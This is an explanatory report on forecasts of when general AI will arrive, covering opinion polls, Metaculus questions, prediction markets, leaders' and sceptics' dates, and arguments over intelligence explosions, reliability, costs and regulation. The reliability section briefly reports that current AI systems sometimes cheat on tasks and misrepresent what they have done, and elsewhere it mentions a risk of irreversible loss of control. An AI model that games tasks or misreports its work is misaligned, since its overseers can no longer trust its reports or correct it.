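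Americans can expect AI to bring economic gains and still be pessimistic overall. ПРАЙМ's *Американцы считают, что ИИ уничтожит рабочие места* (2026) reports on an October 2026 online poll of more than 7,300 US adults by the news site Axios and the research firm CivicScience. Those who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by ten percentage points, but pessimists led by 30 points on whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

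Attitudes also seem to change slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%. The differences are within the margin of error, although AI improved a great deal that year.

In Anthropic's YouGov survey, people were most open to AI's help with the tasks they thought it did best, but nearly half still wanted no AI involvement in their own work on those tasks. Among people who used AI every day at work, 54% were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it at work.

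Outside the United States, attitudes vary with income. Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. The Insider's *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude* reports that users in Africa and South Asia were twice as likely as those in Europe and America to say that nothing about AI worried them. They also more often saw AI as a way around a shortage of teachers or capital. Everyone interviewed had already chosen to use AI, so other people in their countries may be less enthusiastic.

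British research by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes found that people have nuanced views of AI's effects on society that don't depend on technical knowledge. AI researchers often assume that people distrust AI because they don't understand it, according to a University College London survey described in Communications of the ACM, but the British research suggests otherwise. The YouGov survey suggests the same for the United States. People who used AI every day, both at work and at home, trusted AI companies more than other Americans did, but 74% of these daily users wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public.

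## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Almost anyone can join a forecasting platform or prediction market, whereas pollsters and survey organisers choose whom to ask. The best-known results come from two questions that Metaculus has kept open since 2020. In late October 2026, the median date among Metaculus users was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. Each date is for a system passing a short list of tests, though people who quote the dates often mention only "AGI".

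### What counts as weakly general AI

One system must pass all four of these tests, which the question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

| Test | Requirement | Have current systems met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass as human in a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Disputed |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Probably |
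| Mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages | Probably |
| Atari game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

The system must also be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game, so four separate programs joined together would not qualify. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus later dropped that limit and replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title with "weakly general AI".

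Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a claim, passed on by the AI commentator Ethan Mollick in March 2026, that AI has met all four criteria for weak AGI except the Atari game. According to the claim, GPT-3 passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 a weak Turing test. The Turing test result is doubtful. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this test was the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus' administrators have also interpreted it as requiring well-informed judges, so fooling casual users would not be enough.

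The question closes when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The official date is then the day the developers first described the system publicly, which may be long before the vote.

### What counts as the first general AI system

The harder question also has four tests, but only *some* people need to be able to pass them. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, gives the first as a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the machine. The system must also:

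- score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt
- have general robotic skills, such as assembling a model car from instructions

GPT-4o averaged 88.7% on MMLU, so newer models can probably pass the academic test. Models have also become much better at programming, although developers rarely report results on APPS. The robotics requirement is probably the main obstacle. It also makes the question a poor guide to when AI could do most office work, because that work doesn't require a robot.

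### How the dates have moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the readings up to 2023, and Longterm Wiki preserved the March 2026 reading. The others come from Metaculus. A dash means no reading is available.

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for the first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
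| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when both medians moved at least 16 years earlier. Throughout 2021, the weaker question's median had drifted later. This puzzled a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, because research that year had strongly suggested that larger models would keep improving. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, which was clearly relevant to the criteria because it was a single system that could both hold a conversation and play Atari games. One forecaster, who had doubted that anyone would bother to combine the two, changed their forecast from 2034 to 2026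 in response.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), moved 16 months later, although AI's scores on most tests rose. This was mainly because time passed and no system met the criteria. In August 2025, the forecast was a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between each date and the next, about 36% of it falls before late July 2026. A forecaster who learned only that the question was still open should have removed that 36% and taken the median of the rest, which is in mid-2029.

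The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, nearly a year earlier than that. Forecasters seem to have become more optimistic about AI, but not enough to offset the months that had passed. The calculation somewhat overstates the expected delay, because an existing system could still turn out to qualify, which would resolve the question to a past date.

This kind of delay is likely for the Atari test because no company has much to gain from passing it. Metaculus has a separate question with a much stricter limit, on when AI will learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 30 minutes. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* was July 2025. By November 2025, it was April 2026. The forecast date moved back nine months in about 11 months, so it remained roughly half a year away.

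Both main medians moved earlier again between July and October 2026, possibly in part because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The model did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The Atari test requires a similar skill. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software tailored to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard set-up.

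Metaculus' list of reasons does not help explain the changes. Users can vote on factors that might affect the date. On the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the most popular factor in October 2025 was a Chinese war over Taiwan, followed by an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. Serious suggestions, such as delays in connecting data centres to the grid, had one vote or none.

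### Combining the crowd's answers

Metaculus uses each person's latest prediction and gives newer predictions more weight. Suppose six people predicted 2035 several years ago and four others predicted 2029 this month. Without weights, the median is 2035. If each new prediction counts twice, the total weight is eight for 2029 and six for 2035, so the median becomes 2029. The median can therefore change a lot even when most forecasters haven't updated their predictions, and the roughly 1,800 forecasters listed on the weaker question don't all influence its median equally.

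Old predictions may still be affecting the crowd forecast. On 26 October 2026, the weaker question's lower quartile was 23 September, more than a month earlier, so the crowd gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. Some forecasters may believe Astra qualifies, while others may not have updated their answers.

The crowd is also self-selected. People who choose to answer questions about AGI are probably more interested in AI than most, and perhaps more impressed by it. Metaculus scores its users to encourage accuracy, but they may wait decades for a score on the weaker question, which is scheduled to stay open until 2200 unless it resolves sooner.

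Different groups also answer different questions. About 360 people have predicted how long superintelligence will take after weakly general AI, and their median is 28 months. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians from different groups don't have to add up, and a superintelligence might still lack a robot body, but a timeline built from Metaculus' headline dates will put events in a strange order.

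### What a market price leaves out

Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets that use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Because trading has costs, a price is only a rough guide to the probability. One contract on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a chance of about 66%. A "yes" cost 68.3 cents and a "no" 37.3 cents, or $1.056 together for a payout of one dollar. Someone who believed the chance was 65% would expect to lose money on either side, even before fees, so they would have no reason to correct the price.

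The gap widens when the payout is years away. At 4% annual interest, a dollar due at the end of 2030 was worth about 85 cents at the end of 2026. A trader who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by then should pay at most 43 cents for either a "yes" or a "no". If the two prices add up to a dollar, this trader has no reason to buy either one when "yes" costs between 43 and 57 cents, unless the platform pays interest on the money.

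The wording of a contract can matter more than either cost. In early 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi had contracts on whether OpenAI would *announce* AGI that year, priced at 27% and 24%. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed whether Astra was AGI and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test. Traders holding a contract like those from 2025 could dispute whether a president's personal opinion is a company announcement.

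Traders on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had a similar complaint. The market stood at 29% in March 2025, and its resolution depended on whether "industry experts" agreed. One trader objected that such experts are biased, and another bet on "no" because of the Atari test and the requirement for a single system.

### Prices for AGI by 2030

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Manifold and Metaculus. Its yearly AGI figures appear to come from a series of Manifold markets that define AGI as AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. The real-money prices are taken from a secondary source, TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which does not give the contracts' full terms.

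| Source | Date of reading | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest | June 2026 | AGI before 2030 | 49% |
| AI Digest | June 2026 | AGI before 2031 | 57% |
| Kalshi | January 2026 | OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | 40% |
| Polymarket | Early 2026 | AGI by 2027 | 9% |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | First general AI system | 50% by November 2030 |
| Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question | Undated | First general AI system | Expected in 2036 |

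Averaging Kalshi's 40% and AI Digest's 57% would not give the market's probability of AGI by the end of 2030, because the two figures don't refer to the same event. OpenAI could meet the terms of Kalshi's contract with a system that can't assemble a model car, which would leave the Metaculus question unresolved. Google could also build a system that passes every Metaculus test without OpenAI having met Kalshi's terms.

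Two forecasts with the same criteria can still differ because sites report them differently. Metaculus gives a median for the general question, while Manifold's copy gives an average date, with possible answers running to 2100. The copy also had only 23 traders, compared with about 1,900 forecasters on the original.

AI Digest's list shows how much wording matters within a single collection. In June 2026 it gave a 30% chance that AGI would be able to do any computer-based task in an hour by the end of 2026, but only 27% for AGI before 2028, even though that deadline is later. Thin trading may also cause some of the oddities, such as the list's 75% for both AGI before 2037 and AGI before 2038, which leaves almost no chance of AGI arriving during 2037.

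### Earlier dates than experts or the public

The Metaculus crowd expects general AI sooner than most expert panels do. Its median and quartiles in October 2026 imply a chance of roughly 55% by the end of 2031. Forecasts from LEAP's experts implied 5% to 8% for their own definition of AGI, and the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave about 20% for high-level machine intelligence. Both of those milestones are much harder than passing the four tests in the Metaculus question, so differences in optimism explain only part of the gap.

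LEAP's panel predicted the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and someone copied the question to Manifold, which allows a fairer comparison. On Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the middle of the traders' distribution is between 20% and 25%, compared with 18% for LEAP's experts and 10% for the public. The traders are again slightly beyond the experts and far from the public, but only five people had traded.

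Forecasting an early date does not necessarily reflect poor judgement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated recent AI progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. The AI Futures Project still expects faster progress than the Metaculus crowd does.

### AI systems enter the contests

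On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Entrants forecast many kinds of events, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre construction.

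Most of these systems are ordinary language models with extra software that guides their research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it put the probability at 7%, mainly because several unlikely things would all have to go right. Developers can also test a system on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then adjust the software after checking its forecast. They can't do this with human forecasters, who can't erase their memory of the event.

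AI systems also trade. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September, and a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because successful traders attract more attention than unsuccessful ones. Preseen did not reach the top five in the Metaculus Cup.

AI forecasters may be least useful on questions about AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI forecasters may share the human habit of starting from historical rates and adjusting only slightly, which usually works well. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that instructing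 an AI to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the AI then gives higher numbers for every question about AI without really working out what fast progress would change.

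## Company leaders, sceptics and the arguments for fast and slow progress

Most forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold are anonymous and rarely explain the dates they predict. The best-known optimists and sceptics argue publicly, so it is easier to tell what evidence would support each side.

### Dates and definitions

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI": millions of systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working at machine speed | Possibly by January 2028 |
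| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | An AI that can build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI: human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person | About 2035 |
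| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Human-level AI, which he thinks needs a new design | Several years to a decade from October 2024 |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | AI as flexible, resourceful and reliable as people | Has bet against a related list of feats by the end of 2027 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton | AI that transforms the economy and society | Decades |

Amodei's date comes from a January 2026 essay in which, according to Semafor, he argued that powerful AI could be two years away and that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". He also said it might take considerably longer, so January 2028 is closer to his earliest plausible date than to a median. OpenAI's date is a target, and when Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced it in October 2025, he said the company might totally fail to meet it.

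Hassabis's forecast has changed the most in the past year. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he thought in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away, suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and gave 2028 or 2029 in August. His standard for AGI may be very high. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only the physics of the early 1900s could arrive at relativity by itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Fortune (2026) that AI might not match Einstein in the next few years but probably would within 20 years. If AGI requires passing the Einstein Test, the two men disagree more than their general alarm about AI would suggest.

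Karpathy gave his estimate of a decade in October 2025. He has since used AI to run experiments that improve AI systems, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). But *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) includes Karpathy among those who say that research done by AI has so far found only the easiest improvements. Ord focuses more on costs than on dates, and thinks the methods behind recent progress are becoming too expensive to keep scaling up.

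Marcus has publicly bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI will manage fewer than eight of ten difficult feats by the end of 2027. The feats include writing a Pulitzer-quality book, making a Nobel-worthy discovery and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. A win for Marcus would not prove that AGI is far off, because a system could do most office work without managing eight of the ten.

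In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable but argue that organisations will take decades to change around it. An AI that passed Clark's test in 2028 would contradict their forecast only if its effects on the economy also came quickly.

Some people have changed their minds about the speed of AI progress without publishing a new date. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, long expected AI to develop fairly gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

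### The official range

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 governments, considers a very wide range of outcomes plausible by 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example if data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed the four scenarios behind that range, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest scenario, AI matches or exceeds people across most or all mental abilities by 2030. Neither body says how likely each outcome is. Amodei's and Karpathy's forecasts both fall within the range, so it can't be used to determine which is more likely.

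The range has narrowed a little since its publication in early 2026. Progress can no longer stall at its 2025 level, because the models released since then score well above that level on every general measure in use, but it could still stall at a higher one.

### Do company leaders exaggerate?

Like their staff, company leaders have a financial interest in high expectations. Quartz reads Amodei's essay partly as a "positioning statement" by the head of a leading laboratory. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That is a good reason to give his evidence more weight than his tone, though it doesn't show that he invented his dates.

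The best reply is that people with much less to gain share the leaders' central concern. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may soon compress years of its own progress into months. Their 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto. Four list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and most of the others work at universities or research institutes. Their agreement is limited, though, because the paper calls an explosion possible, and someone could sign it whether they put the chance at 10% or 80%.

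Another common reply is that no company would advertise a product by warning that it might kill everyone. This argument is weaker, because a company that gives such a warning is also telling investors that its product is extremely powerful, and it may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Sceptics have interests too, since LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds an alternative to today's language models, and Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor have written books criticising claims about AI. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in their paper. Because both sides have motives, there is reason to prefer claims that outsiders can check, such as METR's findings at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted important evidence even in that case.

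### Will AI's help with AI research sustain itself?

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow, because improvements may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.

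Some of the public disagreement is only about words. METR (2026) lists three meanings of "recursive self-improvement": any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and research that needs no people. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading figures thought AI had reached the singularity, which it defined as the point when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That has clearly happened in the loosest of METR's senses, and few sceptics would deny it, but the two stronger senses are what matter for forecasts.

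**The case for an explosion** starts with how many researchers AI could stand in for. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. Once AI is as good as human experts at AI research, OpenAI would therefore have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is two million to 200 million.

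Extra researchers help less if good ideas are running out. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement leads to a larger one, and fades if *r* is below 1.

Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The average implies that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

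4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation is correct, but its inputs are weak. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for *r* extends well below 1, to 0.38 in one of them. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues say this would make *r* too high. They also list omissions that would make it too low, such as improvements made after a model's main training run.

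Time may be a tighter limit than ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't run away towards infinity unless the time for each feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the calculation above, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. If every doubling took at least three months, progress would end up one and a half times as fast as today, instead of ten times.

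That limit is not absolute, because one training run could deliver several doublings and companies can improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from the beginning. Nobody knows how far such methods can go. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, so a very large acceleration is possible even if that most extreme case is ruled out.

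**The case against an explosion in the near future** rests on estimates of how much AI now helps AI research. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that research effort has tripled every year and that this has made algorithms three times as efficient each year. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For AI to sustain its own progress, those seven points must make AI research about three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point, which makes research a little under twice as productive over seven points. On these figures, AI progress would slow if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

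The margin is small, however. The 15% threshold assumes that research effort and algorithms improve at the same rate, or an *r* of roughly 1. The threshold falls to 11% if *r* is 1.4, close to the average in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and to 8%, which AI has already passed, if *r* is 1.9. The two papers measure research effort differently, so this comparison is rough, but uncertainty about *r* alone could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and his co-authors also think the gain per point has been rising. They published their estimate before METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If METR is right, that suggests a stronger loop. Naam thinks spending may explain the acceleration, so he would expect it to fade when budgets stop growing so quickly.

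Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that part's computing use to zero, the whole process becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving. Cunningham and his co-authors call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can test its ideas with little computing power, as in making models run faster, and less with a model's basic design, where a proper test may require a large training run.

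The growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies would be the clearest evidence. Outside estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year. If that rate increases several-fold before 2031 while staff and computing power grow no faster than now, the loop is probably sustaining itself. If the rate rises and falls with budgets, Naam's explanation is better. Checking this would require companies to publish much more data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to make them do so.

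### Are current methods enough?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who responded, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey asked about a method rather than a date, although people often quote that figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect someone to find the missing ideas by 2030. Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a current approach. If a company adds long-term memory to a language model and trains it by trial and error on real jobs, one researcher may call that more scaling and another a new method. The result mainly counts against the simple view that companies will reach AGI by building larger versions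 of what they already have.

LeCun offers a more specific objection. He argues that language models learn from too narrow a source to understand the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as a large model's training text, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that AI must learn from video and other sensory data to predict how the world changes, and that producing text one fragment at a time won't lead to human-level intelligence.

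His comparison shows how differently children and language models learn, but not that vision is necessary, since people blind from birth think as well as anyone else. Video is also far more repetitive than text, so each byte usually provides less information. The argument is more persuasive for robots than for programming, mathematics and office work.

Hassabis is optimistic about timelines but agrees that AI still needs advances such as continual learning, better memory, sounder reasoning and more consistent performance. Today's models don't automatically update what they know after a new experience, so an AI that spends a month on a job doesn't improve at it as a new employee would. LEAP's experts picked this weakness as the one most likely to last. Hassabis expects researchers to solve these problems in two or three years, while Karpathy expects a similar list to take about ten. They disagree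 mostly about how quickly research will go, which depends partly on whether AI can speed it up.

Chan and colleagues predict that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Optimists reply, with good reason, that models can learn from their own attempts instead, through reinforcement learning. This requires answers that can be checked quickly. Much of AI research has such answers, but in biology checking one may require an experiment that takes weeks.

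Clark's forecast could come true and Karpathy could still be right about AGI if progress speeds up in only some kinds of work. Cunningham and his co-authors describe such a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at coding and mathematics, while its other economically valuable abilities improve no faster than before.

Continual learning would be a good test of LeCun's view of language models. If by 2030 a system built on one can join an unfamiliar workplace and improve steadily at the job for several months without its developer retraining it, he will have been wrong about how far this kind of AI can go. If the leading companies have instead switched to a different design, he will have been right about the method, even if human-level AI arrives earlier than he expected.

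### Can unreliable systems replace people?

A small risk of error at each step adds up over a long job. If a task has 100 steps and each must succeed, an AI that gets 99% of steps right finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 99% of the time. Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, calls this the "march of nines". In his experience, each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before, so an impressive demonstration may come years before a product people can rely on.

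Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents might have a roughly constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If *h* is an agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* would then be 0.5^(*t*/*h*). Its 80% horizon would be about a third of *h*, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth.

The risk of failure could instead decrease as the task goes on, because an agent that has made a sound start may be less likely to fail later. The last column illustrates this case using 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^0.7).

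| Length of task | Chance of success with constant risk | Chance of success with falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 87% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 3% |

If the risk of failure fell as a task went on, agents would occasionally complete very long tasks but be less dependable on short ones. Under either pattern, employers could not leave an AI unsupervised on work that must be correct.

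The reply is that many jobs don't require success at the first attempt. If a computer can check the result, an AI that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in four independent attempts 94% of the time. If a person must check it, delegation saves time on average when the AI's chance of success is greater than the time needed to check the work divided by the time needed to do it. For example, if a task takes ten hours to do and three to check, and a person redoes it whenever the AI fails, an AI with a 50% success rate reduces the expected human time to eight hours. An 80% success rate reduces it to five hours, while a 20% success rate raises it to 11.

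The same system can be valuable to programmers and useless to other people because programmers can check its work with automatic tests, while a lawyer may need almost as long to check an argument as to write one. Checking is even harder when the work is dishonest. Chan and colleagues, who expect rapid progress, acknowledge that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done.

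It also separates helping people from replacing them. Someone still has to check the work and repair the failures, so a company that saves half of its employees' time may need fewer of them but can't do without them. Even OpenAI's agents needed help with most four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 study that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This supports the sceptics, although agents only have to become reliable enough to make checking their work worthwhile, and that level varies by job.

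By 2031, OpenAI's figures could help to settle whether agents' unreliability is a temporary problem. If agents complete well over 90% of day-long tasks without help, and the company has stopped reviewing most of their work, it was temporary. Naam put the agents' 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks at only about 16 minutes, compared with several hours on METR's benchmark. If the 80% horizon on those real tasks stays below an hour while the 50% horizon keeps growing, Karpathy's "march of nines" is the better guide.

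### Do running costs cancel the gains?

Ord argues that much of the recent progress came from using more computing power each time a model answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and agents may run for hours. A company pays for training once, but it pays for this extra computing on every task.

He also thinks companies have used up a cheap source of improvement in training. When reinforcement learning took 1% of the training budget, a company could spend ten times as much on it and raise its total bill by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the total bill five and a half times as large.

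According to Epoch's data, however, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a mathematics test, has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the test. Chan and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that software is improving quickly, although cheaper hardware explains part of the fall.

Ord and Epoch are measuring different things, so both can be right. Companies are spending more and more to reach the best performance available, even though the price of matching last year's performance falls quickly. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily AI use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August, apparently after staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. By October it had reached $2,400. OpenAI's models were becoming cheaper for a given task throughout this period, so its researchers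 must have been giving them far more work.

METR tried to compare the cost of people and AI agents in a research contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, but calls this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026, and they made only small contributions. An agent that spends the full $10,000 must find a gain of at least 4% to match people on cost.

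Even a large cost disadvantage might not last long. If an AI can do a job but costs four times as much as a person, it would become the cheaper option in less than eight months at Epoch's slowest rate, a ninefold fall in price each year. High running costs therefore delay when a new ability becomes affordable, probably by months or a year or two, but are unlikely to cancel the gain. Ord's argument about training is a more serious challenge to fast forecasts because it concerns whether companies can afford to develop the next ability at all.

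Repeating METR's comparison would be a useful test. If agents improve on the contest's latest record for well under $2,500 per 1% before 2031, cost isn't holding back automated research. If each new generation of agents needs several times the budget of the last to make similar progress, Ord is right that recent growth can't continue.

### Will pauses or regulation slow development?

Most forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and Kokotajlo and Lifland now state this as a condition of their own forecasts. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare to slow it down. Their proposals include safety requirements for continued development, options to pause particular work in data centres, and limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* calls the last proposal a speed limit.

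If METR's trend continues, AI would reach a one-work-year time horizon at 80% reliability between June 2028 and May 2031, depending on the doubling time. Delaying that milestone past the end of 2031 would take a complete halt of 42 months at the fastest rate of progress, but only seven months at the slowest. A short pause would therefore be enough only if progress is already fairly slow.

A speed limit that allowed AI to improve at its recent pace and no faster would prevent an intelligence explosion, but it would not change forecasts that extrapolate recent trends. A government that wanted AI in 2031 to be much less capable than those trends imply would have to set a much stricter limit.

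There are good reasons to doubt that governments will act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Competition also makes it harder for governments to slow AI development, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei wants democracies to be careful and to stay ahead of autocracies, but those aims will sometimes conflict. An intelligence explosion would begin with AI that companies use internally for research, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies must report about it.

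Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to HotNews.ro. Evaluators can find problems, but they slow development only if someone has the power to act on their findings.

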